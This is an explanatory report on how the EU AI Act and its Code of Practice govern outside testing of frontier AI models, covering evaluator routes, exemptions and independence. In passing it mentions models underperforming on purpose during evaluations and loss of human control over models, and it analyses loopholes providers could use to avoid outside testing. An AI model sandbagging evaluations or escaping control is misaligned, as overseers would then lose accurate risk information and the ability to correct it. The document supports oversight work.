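# External evaluator access under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

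## The law, the Code and the three ways an outsider can test a model

External evaluator access allows people outside an AI company to test its models for dangers. They may need a model before its public release, or a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and usually only the company can supply these. Two texts govern this access in the European Union. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (the Code), published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act's rules for these models. The Code contains the rules on testers whom a company brings in itself. The Act also allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to arrange its own tests of a model.

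### Which models the rules cover

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained component, and it becomes a system, such as a chatbot, once someone adds further parts such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The definition in *Article 3* excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Because "a wide range" is hard to measure, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes an indicator that a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

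The Act's duties to test for danger apply only to the few general-purpose models that carry what it calls systemic risk. Under Article 3, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the firms and products that depend on the model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes systemic risk more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. The Code names four such risks that every company following it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

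According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

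Capabilities are hard to measure against a moving frontier, so the Act uses training computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the indicator for a general-purpose model. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations every second would need about 317 years to reach that figure, and ten thousand of them would need about twelve days. Better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less computation, so the Commission can amend the threshold. It can also designate a model that falls below it.

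Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition or of learning that the model will meet it, which can be before training ends. If the company does not give notice, the Commission may still designate the model. A company above the threshold may also contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

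All these duties fall on the "provider", which is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that putting the model inside the provider's own product can be enough. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers based outside the EU that place models on the EU market, so a Californian laboratory that does this has the same duties as a French one.

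### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 is the central provision for models with systemic risk. It contains four duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55*:

- The provider must evaluate the model, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it.
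- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
- It must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyber-attack.

None of the four obligations in Article 55 mentions outside testers. On that wording alone, a provider could do all the testing with its own staff, provided the testing was good enough. The commitment to bring in outsiders comes from the Code.

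The second paragraph of Article 55 links the Act to the Code. It lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor such a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55 does not list these means. A provider outside the Code therefore has no express duty under this article to engage an outside evaluator, though the article does not prevent the Commission from finding purely internal testing inadequate.

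### What the Code is, and what signing it proves

Independent experts prepared the Code in a process open to many kinds of participant, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code has three chapters with separate authors. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and it contains all the Code's material on outside evaluators. Its title page lists nine chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. The three chairs were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

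The chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has ten broad commitments, each with numbered "Measures" that spell out what to do, followed by appendices with further requirements. Providers also sign up to the appendices, one of which contains the main rule on outside testing.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider that signs is called a Signatory. In April 2026 the Commission's list had 28 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. Many of the 28 are small firms that probably have no model in the systemic-risk class, so the number of signatures doesn't indicate well how much outside testing to expect.

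The Code's opening objectives state that adherence to it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board (the body that represents the member states) consider the Code an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, but the Commission can still examine whether a particular provider's evaluations met the standard in Article 55. According to the Commission, Signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would if they demonstrated compliance in other ways.

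A Signatory that skips an outside evaluation the Code calls for has broken a commitment in a voluntary document. Whether it has also infringed Article 55 is less clear, and would presumably depend on the rest of its testing and what else it could show the Commission.

The Code itself is also subject to review. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the Article 55 obligations, regularly monitor whether they achieve their objectives, and publish its assessment of their adequacy.

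### What a model evaluation is

The Code's glossary describes a model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk. Under Measure 3.2, providers use evaluations to assess a model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) and effects. The methods range from sets of questions with known answers to human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers have a chance of finding behaviour nobody thought to look for.

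In a simple test for cyber offence, an evaluator might build 50 small computer networks, plant one security flaw in each, and hide a password that only someone exploiting the flaw can read. The model gets a command line and a time limit. If it recovers 20 of the passwords, it scores 40 per cent, and the evaluator can compare that with the scores of earlier models or human specialists.

If the evaluator has only the public version, which the provider has trained to refuse hacking requests, the score might be close to zero. That score would fairly reflect how the model responds to a plain request, but it would be a poor measure of what the model could do for an attacker who got round the refusals. To measure the underlying skill, the evaluator needs a helpful-only version, without the training that makes the model refuse. The result can therefore depend on which version is tested, even when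 the tasks are identical, and the provider controls who gets which version.

Even a sound test score is only one input to the provider's risk assessment. Under the Code, the provider also gathers information that does not depend on the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. It then compares the result with the acceptance criteria it must describe and justify in its safety framework. Outside evaluators contribute to this process, but the provider decides whether to release the model.

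### Three routes for an outside tester

**An evaluator engaged by the provider.** Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter commits Signatories to having qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. "Independent external" means that the person or organisation has no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory and reaches conclusions free from its control. The testing is part of the full risk assessment that a Signatory carries out at least before it places the model on the market. The Signatory may have to repeat parts of that assessment later, for instance when it has grounds to believe that its original reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. Appendix 3.5 exempts a Signatory from external testing if the model is similarly safe or safer than a model already accepted, or if the Signatory searched early and still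 failed to appoint anyone qualified.

**A researcher with access after release.** Measure 3.5 covers monitoring of models already on the market. To support this, Signatories commit to giving "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The access includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before an answer, where this is available. Researchers apply, and the provider selects among them using criteria it has published. Similarly safe or safer models are again exempt.

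**An expert appointed by the Commission.** This route comes from the Act itself, so it applies to every provider, whether or not it has signed the Code. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to check a provider's compliance when the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) or other technical means. The request must state its reasons, a deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. A Commission regulation of July 2026 adds procedural detail.

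| Route | Who chooses the tester | When | Legal basis | Can the provider refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator engaged by the provider | The provider | Before release, and at some later reassessments | The Code, Appendix 3.5 | It can turn down any candidate, but a Signatory can do without an evaluator only under the two exemptions |
| Researcher with access after release | The provider, using published criteria | While the model is on the market | The Code, Measure 3.5 | It can reject an applicant, but a Signatory can withhold access altogether only for a similarly safe or safer model |
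| Expert appointed by the Commission | The Commission | When the AI Office lacks information on compliance or investigates a systemic risk | AI Act, Article 92 | No; refusal exposes it to fines |

Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5 are different provisions, but they sit in the same chapter and both concern "independent external evaluators", so a bare reference to "3.5" is ambiguous. Measure 3.5, unlike Appendix 3.5, contains the Code's non-retaliation clause, a promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators who keep to certain conditions. It also contains the rule that a provider cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, which Appendix 3.5 lacks. An evaluator hired before release under Appendix 3.5 who wants that protection should get it written into the contract. A provider that opens its released model to researchers under Measure 3.5 must still meet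 its commitment to have outsiders test the model before release.

### When the rules apply

Providers' duties, including those in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, as its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

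According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the AI Office planned to spend the year between the first two dates helping providers comply, particularly those that adhered to the Code.

The Digital Omnibus left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The rules it postponed, to December 2027 and August 2028, were those for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. News reports that the EU has delayed the AI Act can therefore mislead readers about general-purpose models.

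## Deciding whether outsiders must test a model, and for which risks

For each systemic risk it identifies in its model, a Signatory must have outsiders test the model unless one of two exemptions applies. The first applies if, for that risk, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. If it is not, the Signatory must look for a qualified outside evaluator, and the second exemption applies only if an early search fails. The Signatory's own staff must test the model even if an exemption applies.

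The wording implies that a provider should decide separately for each systemic risk whether it needs outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 calls for outside evaluations "with regards to the systemic risk", and Appendix 2.2 treats a model as similarly safe or safer only in relation to a particular risk. A provider may therefore need outsiders for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the hypothetical developer likewise reduces external evaluation only for the risks where it has established similarity.

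Whenever a full risk assessment is due, the provider has to decide whether outsiders must test the model. This applies to the assessment before release and to any later reassessment. A provider's most capable models also need a full assessment at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. The provider can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate, so a six-monthly assessment does not always require new outside tests.

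Between full assessments, providers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which are often automated and need not involve outsiders. METR suggests running them, for example, at each doubling of effective training computation and before giving the model new tools. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that, depending on the results, the provider may have to assess the model more extensively. If that leads to a full assessment, the provider has to decide again whether outsiders must test the model.

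### The list of risks

Outsiders have to test only for the risks on the provider's list. The Code's four named risks are always on it, whatever the provider thinks of their likelihood. Samwald and colleagues define them as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive.
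- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

This fixed list was wider than the ones companies had chosen for themselves. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), no company's safety framework at the time covered all four risks comprehensively. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

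Any other risk goes on the list only if the provider identifies it as systemic. The provider starts from the five broad types of risk in the Act's definition of systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, non-discrimination and the environment, and risks from child sexual abuse material. The provider then checks each candidate against the rest of the definition and considers factors such as how fast the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it.

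Suppose a provider discovers that its model ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. The provider might accept that this is a real harm but conclude that it is not a systemic risk, because the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities and much weaker models do the same. The Code would then not require outsiders to test for it before release. The Code lists discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk for providers to consider, but considering it does not by itself trigger a test. Some harms to rights are covered by the manipulation category, which mentions the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. How the Code should treat risks to rights was disputed throughout the drafting.

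The provider's discretion over the list has some limits. If the meaning of Appendix 1 is unclear, Signatories must interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. They must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. The AI Office could therefore send a provider evidence that a rights risk is systemic, and the provider would have to consider it. Under the Code, however, the provider still decides which risks to identify as systemic.

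### When a model is similarly safe or safer

Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, explained this exemption by supposing that Anthropic trains Opus and two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the smaller models similar safeguards, most of the effort goes into Opus. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging".

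The number of models is a practical reason to exempt some of them from outside evaluation. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number above the Act's computation threshold at about 33. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and it cites estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. The counts of models and providers are not directly comparable, because one provider can have several models. But without an exemption, every minor variant of a large model would need its own outside evaluators.

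The comparison starts with a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions under Appendix 2.1:

- Its provider either placed it on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and delivered the Model Report (the document that explains the assessment) to the AI Office.
- The Signatory has "sufficient visibility" into the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
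- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a Signatory has sufficient visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model if the Signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Downloading another company's open model may not be enough, since its developer may not have released the training data or test results.

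The report requirement also affects timing in Campos's example. If Anthropic released all three models on the same day, Opus could serve as the reference for the others only after the AI Office had received the report on Opus.

The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference model, all of them for the risk in question:

1. After identifying the model's risks, the Signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
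2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks can be "light-weight" but must be at least state of the art. The Signatory may disregard a minor increase in capabilities if it does not materially increase the risk.
3. There is no known difference between the models, for example in architecture or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable ground to think that the risk has materially increased.

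The Signatory must add "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty when it judges the scores, the other differences and its visibility into the reference model. The Code gives no figure, so METR reuses whatever margin the developer has set for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

The Code's glossary specifies that such comparisons are between single versions of models. A favourable result for one version does not show that another version with more tools or fewer safeguards would get the same result.

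The text exempts providers from four duties for the smaller models: outside evaluation before release, free access for outside researchers afterwards, six-monthly updates of the Model Report, and publication of a summary. The exemption from updates applies only if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk on the list. The text does not remove internal evaluation altogether. These exemptions are narrower than Campos suggested when he said that a provider would have "very few specific things to do" on the smaller models.

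A reference model can also lose its status, for instance after an incident that casts doubt on its safety. The Signatory then has six months either to find another reference model or to carry out everything it had been exempted from, including the outside evaluation. This rule does not require the Signatory to withdraw the dependent model in the meantime.

If the incident was serious, another provision may apply before the six months are up. A Signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include a serious incident with a "similar model", a term that covers safe reference models under the Code's glossary. A serious incident with the reference model can therefore require the Signatory to reassess the dependent model "within a reasonable amount of time", which may be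 well under six months.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider has released a large model, Alder, after a full assessment, and the AI Office has received the report. The provider now wants to release Birch, a smaller model with extra training on computer code. The provider's staff run both models on four sets of tasks, with 400 questions in each biology set and 200 tasks in each hacking set. They have decided in advance that Birch must score at least five points lower than Alder on every set. Equal scores would satisfy the basic rule, but this safety margin is one way to allow for measurement error.

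| Risk | Task set | Alder | Birch | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Virology questions | 46% | 40% | −6 |
| CBRN | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 41% | 35% | −6 |
| Cyber offence | Breaking into practice networks | 24% | 37% | +13 |
| Cyber offence | Exploiting known website flaws | 22% | 16% | −6 |

For CBRN, Birch passes on both sets. The standard error of each difference is about 3.5 points, so a six-point gap is reasonable though not overwhelming evidence that Birch is weaker. The provider still has to apply the other two tests. Birch had the same biology data and safeguards as Alder, it has no new tools, and nobody on the staff can think of a new way it could help an attacker. The exemption holds, so the provider does not need outsiders for CBRN. If Birch could operate laboratory robots, the exemption might fail despite the lower scores, because the robots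 could make a new kind of accident or attack possible.

The exemption fails for cyber offence, so the provider needs an outside evaluator for that risk. Every score must be no higher than the reference model's, so Birch's lower score on website flaws does not make up for its higher score on networks. The provider would also struggle to call the increase minor, since Birch breaks into over 50% more networks than Alder. The provider would have to make separate comparisons for loss of control, harmful manipulation and any other systemic risk it had identified.

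### When the provider finds no evaluator

A Signatory can also go without outside evaluation if it fails to appoint anyone with adequate qualifications, which cover expertise, information security and confidentiality. This applies only if it searched early for evaluators and promptly notified those it identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search. Because this is only an example, a Signatory could search in another way, and a call of that length does not automatically satisfy the condition.

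Soder and Oueslati (2025) had earlier proposed the same four-week period in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They recommended that outside assessment be the default and that providers be exempt only if a search of that length found no qualified assessor. They wanted to allow for the small number of evaluators at the time while giving new ones enough certainty to enter the market. The final Code is more lenient because it also exempts similarly safe or safer models.

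The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this exemption as applying when providers cannot secure evaluators "after reasonable efforts". That paraphrase leaves out the Code's timing requirement, which even a thorough search would not meet if it began too late.

If a Signatory searches for an outside evaluator and fails to find one, it must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how, but the natural way is to widen the safety margin that every such decision must already include. Suppose the provider of Birch has decided that the cyber risk becomes unacceptable at a score of 60 per cent on a harder set of attacks. Its own staff measure 51 per cent, and its usual margin of five points brings the total to 56, which is under the limit. Without an outside check, the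 provider might double the margin to ten points, which brings the total to 61. It would then have to add safeguards and reassess the model, or hold back the release.

The provider chooses both numbers. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers set their own level of acceptable risk but must define it beforehand, so they cannot simply move the limit when a release is at stake. The Code has no equivalent rule that fixes in advance how much a failed search should add to the margin. A provider that added half a point would comply with the letter of the Code, but would probably struggle to defend the figure.

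Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, can ask the AI Office for help with Appendix 3.5. The AI Office "may provide support or resources" but does not have to. The Code does not say what this help would be, though it could presumably include suggesting evaluators. Small firms have no separate exemption from outside testing, although the recitals say that simplified ways of complying should be possible where proportionate. Soder and Oueslati argued that smaller providers depend much more on external expertise than large companies, which can hire specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and disinformation.

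### How far a provider could stretch the exemptions

The benchmark comparison is probably the easiest part to exploit, because the provider chooses and runs the benchmarks. If both models scored almost perfectly on a test, their results would look equal even if the new model were much more dangerous. The requirement that benchmarks be relevant and at least state of the art should rule out such a test. The Code also requires the provider to run the benchmarks under the same Measure as its other model evaluations. That Measure requires serious efforts to bring out a model's full abilities and to prevent it from underperforming on purpose.

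Good benchmarks can still miss a change in risk. METR lists several for each of the four specified risks except harmful manipulation, for which it cites two studies of persuasion. It also warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm. Part of the risk also lies outside the model. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) explains that affordances come from the interaction between a model, its interface and its users. A quick question-and-answer benchmark may therefore give the same score before and after a company connects its model to the internet. The test for other known differences is meant to catch such changes, but it covers only differences that the provider knows about and could reasonably expect to matter.

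Small increases could also add up. If each new model scored one point higher than the last and served as the reference for the next, the fifth successor would be five points above the original, although no single step looked significant. The Code's wording arguably prevents this. A model released after 10 July 2025 can be a reference only if it has completed the full risk assessment, and the six-month rule describes exempt models as having skipped parts of that assessment. On this reading, an exempt model cannot be the reference for another, and each successor has to be compared with the original. A provider could argue that an exempt model has completed every part that applied to it. The Code does not expressly say which reading is correct, but the first fits its purpose better.

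Models from before 10 July 2025 are a more obvious weakness, since they can serve as references even if nobody assessed them under the Code. A company could exempt a new model by comparing it with an old one that no outsider had tested. The other conditions still apply, so known evidence that the old model is dangerous would disqualify it. This route will also become less useful over time, because a new frontier model will usually outscore one from early 2025 on any demanding benchmark. It will mainly be open to smaller and cheaper models.

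Late searches are harder to police because the Code never defines "early". The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a call of the same length followed by the tests takes at least eight weeks, not counting the time needed to choose an evaluator and agree a contract. A provider that opened its call five weeks before a planned release could hardly claim to have left enough time for an outside evaluation. A provider could also open the call in good time but offer so little money, or such restrictive terms, that nobody qualified accepted. The Code sets no minimum terms for the call, but it requires Signatories to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and they must justify any use of the exemption to the AI Office.

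The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, could provide more precise rules. The European Commission says the Taskforce's purpose is to help Signatories apply the Code coherently. It would be a suitable place to agree how many weeks before release a search has to start.

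## Choosing an evaluator who is independent and qualified

A provider that needs external evaluators to test for a risk chooses them itself. The AI Act has no register of licensed evaluators for general-purpose models, and the Code does not require anyone to approve the provider's choice. The Code does require the evaluator to be independent of the provider and adequately qualified for the risk. Both requirements are short and leave a good deal to interpretation. The AI Office has been working on more precise ones since June 2026.

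### What independence means

An independent external evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues extends the first condition to the Signatory's subsidiaries and associates. An evaluator that cannot survive without the Signatory's money is not independent, even if its contract guarantees that it can reach its own conclusions.

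The Code does not define the three kinds of dependence. Financial dependence most naturally means that the evaluator needs the provider's money to keep going. Management dependence would exist if the provider appointed the evaluator's directors, or if the two shared executives. Operational dependence is harder to define. An evaluator that could work only with the provider's engineers and tools would seem to be operationally dependent. But every outside evaluator relies on the provider for access to an unreleased model, and Appendix 3.5 obliges the provider to give that access. This reliance can't count as dependence, because then no outside evaluator would qualify.

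An evaluator must be free from control, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is a minimum, so an evaluator needs both, even if it has never taken money from the provider.

The Code does not list the safeguards. A careful evaluator would want the contract to fix the fee in advance and make it payable whatever the results. It would also want the contract to bar the provider from approving or editing the conclusions, and from ending the work early because it dislikes the results so far. The conflict-of-interest policy would cover individual staff members' shares, past jobs, job offers and family ties.

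The definition covers only ties to the provider whose model is being tested. An evaluator owned by a rival company would not depend on the Signatory, though it would have an obvious reason to make the model look dangerous. The only obstacle to using such an evaluator is the requirement for a "suitable" conflict-of-interest policy, and the Code does not explain what makes a policy suitable.

### When payment becomes dependence

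The most important open question is whether an evaluator can be paid by the provider and still count as independent. The wording suggests that it can. The definition mentions contractual safeguards, which presuppose a contract. Appendix 3.5 also requires the Signatory to give evaluators adequate resources, which under Appendix 3.4 include computing and engineering budgets. It would be odd if meeting this duty disqualified the evaluator.

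Other EU rules also require independence. The European Commission's (2025) call for members of the scientific panel excluded anyone employed by or under contract with an AI provider. The Code contains no such ban for evaluators. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year, but the fee may not depend on the result.

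The Code requires "no" financial dependence, rather than "no significant" dependence. A single fee may be harmless, but a provider that commissions tests for every new model can become a customer the evaluator cannot afford to lose. The most plausible reading is that payment for an evaluation becomes dependence only when losing the provider would seriously damage the evaluator. The Code gives no percentage. As a rough comparison, EU Regulation 537/2014 requires a financial auditor that earns more than 15 per cent of its fees from one listed company for three years running to disclose this and discuss safeguards with the company's audit committee.

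### Expertise, security and confidentiality

Appendix 3.5 sets three conditions for adequate qualification. The evaluator must:

- have significant expertise in the risk, and be skilled and experienced in evaluating models;
- have appropriate information-security protocols, both internal and external;
- have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

Many specialists meet only half of the condition on expertise. A virologist may never have tested a model, while a machine-learning engineer may be unable to tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work. Appendix 3.4 deals with this by looking at the team, which must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. It gives three indicative credentials:

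- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a related one.

The three indicative qualifications are joined by "or", so one can be enough to show a particular kind of expertise. Because they are only indicative, a talented hacker with no degree and two years' experience could still qualify. Conversely, a doctorate in virology shows knowledge of biology but does not show that anyone on the team can run a model evaluation. A new organisation has no past evaluations of its own, but it can hire people who have done them elsewhere.

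The Code does not specify a security standard. The appropriate level of security presumably depends on how dangerous the results could be and how much of the model the evaluator can access.

Evaluators must also do the testing themselves, since under Appendix 3.5 they "conduct model evaluations". The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer carried out its own tests, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. Hiring an audit firm only to check the provider's paperwork might be useful, but it would not fulfil this commitment.

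A provider may accept the evaluator's word that it has enough staff for the job. The Code has no similar provision for expertise or independence, so a prudent provider would check those itself and record what it finds.

### Three invented candidates

Suppose the provider of Birch, the model that needs outside testing because it scored so high on hacking tasks, offers €400,000 for an evaluation of cyber offence, and three candidates reply.

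| | Non-profit | Security firm | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | €6 million from foundations | €8 million from clients | Public salaries for six researchers |
| Current support from the provider | None | €3.6 million, mostly for testing its office networks | Computing worth €500,000, for other research |
| Record | Wrote a widely used hacking benchmark | Ten years of security testing, two of testing AI models | Two PhDs and a peer-reviewed evaluation method |
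| Information security | Isolated systems with controlled access | Isolated systems with controlled access | A server shared with other departments |

The non-profit is the easiest case because the fee would make up about 6 per cent of its income that year, and it could carry on without the money. It still needs a contract with safeguards and a conflict-of-interest policy.

Suppose one foundation supplies most of the non-profit's budget, and the foundation's founder owns shares in the provider. The definition also covers the provider's "associates", which the Code does not define. In accounting, an associate is usually a company in which another company holds a large but not controlling stake, so a shareholder's charity is not one. The non-profit would probably pass the test of dependence, but a suitable conflict-of-interest policy should at least require disclosure of the founder's shares.

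The firm may have the best hackers of the three, but it gets 45 per cent of its income from the provider and would probably have to dismiss staff if that work ended. It is hard to say that such a firm has no financial dependence on the provider, and contractual safeguards would not change that. The firm would probably pass if the provider's share were 5 per cent, but the text is unclear about a share of 15 or 20 per cent.

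The university group can accept computing that the provider supplies for the evaluation itself, since the Code requires it. The donated computing for other research could compromise the group's independence, because the provider could withdraw it after an unwelcome result. The researchers would keep their salaries, but their other projects might stop. A provider could argue either way, so it is safer to move that research to a public computing centre before the evaluation begins. The group must also stop using the shared server for this work, or it would probably fail the security condition even if it is independent.

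### Specialists in discrimination and children's safety

The Code ties expertise in outside testing to "the systemic risk", so the right specialist depends on the risks the provider identifies and need not be an expert on weapons or hacking. If a provider identifies discrimination or child sexual abuse material as a systemic risk, it needs evaluators with significant expertise in that subject.

Harmful manipulation is always on the list, so specialists in discrimination can qualify through that risk without any decision by the provider. Someone who has spent three years studying how fraudsters target older people has a relevant credential. A child psychologist could help test whether a model exploits teenagers, provided the tests relate to manipulation on the scale the definition requires.

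They are more likely to fall short on the other half of the condition, experience in testing models. A lawyer at an equality organisation may know exactly how discrimination happens but never have run an evaluation. Because the condition in Appendix 3.4 applies to teams, the organisation could apply jointly with a technical laboratory. The lawyer would design the scenarios and judge the answers, and the laboratory would run enough trials for a meaningful result. One of the Code's recitals also recognises the value of engaging expert or lay representatives of civil society in understanding a model's effects. Such consultation requires no testing experience, but it does not replace an outside evaluation.

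The Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* supports outside evaluation partly because it brings in a broad range of expertise, and asks for more detailed guidance on it in later versions of the Code. Some organisations already combine different kinds of expertise. For example, Transluce, an American non-profit that builds tools for AI oversight, has evaluated how models behave in conversations about mental health. Whether a provider would have to commission such a test under the Code would again depend on its list.

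### The AI Office's work on requirements

In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, the AI Office sought experts for an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications of evaluators whom providers engage under the Code. Experts had nine days to apply, until 21 June. Applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models and their systemic risks, or a record of "thought leadership" on such evaluations, for instance in prominent white papers. These criteria favoured people already in the field. A children's charity with no record on AI evaluation would have had little chance of a place, even though a future evaluation team might lack the charity's knowledge.

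The call excluded the separate criteria for the scientific panel and for Commission-appointed experts. It also simplified applications for members of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators. Members who could show a focus on the topic only had to state their membership. According to the European Commission, the network brings together research institutions, industry and public bodies. It grew out of an online workshop on 13 December 2024 (Werner, 2024, *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks*) and a second workshop on 28 April 2025. More than 70 organisations attended the first. Participants in either workshop belong to the network if they agreed to join. Membership is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is qualified, and it doesn't show that the evaluator is independent of a particular provider.

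Experts from 19 of the 20 organisations selected by the AI Office took part in the workshop on 15 July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office presented a proposal as part of its plan to develop a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Participants were broadly positive but raised questions and concerns, suggested clarifications to the scoring, and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published a report with its answers on 21 October. It describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

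A score could help with cases such as the university group, where the degree of dependence matters. But the Code's definition is a yes-or-no condition, so someone must still decide which score is too low. The announcement also refers to freedom from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Influence is broader than dependence, because a client that supplies 15 per cent of an evaluator's income may well influence it even if the evaluator could survive losing that income.

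The report does not amend the Code, but signatories recognise in a recital that they must interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance. If the AI Office issued a finished scoring system as guidance, signatories would have to take it into account, and a provider that chose a low-scoring evaluator would be expected to explain why.

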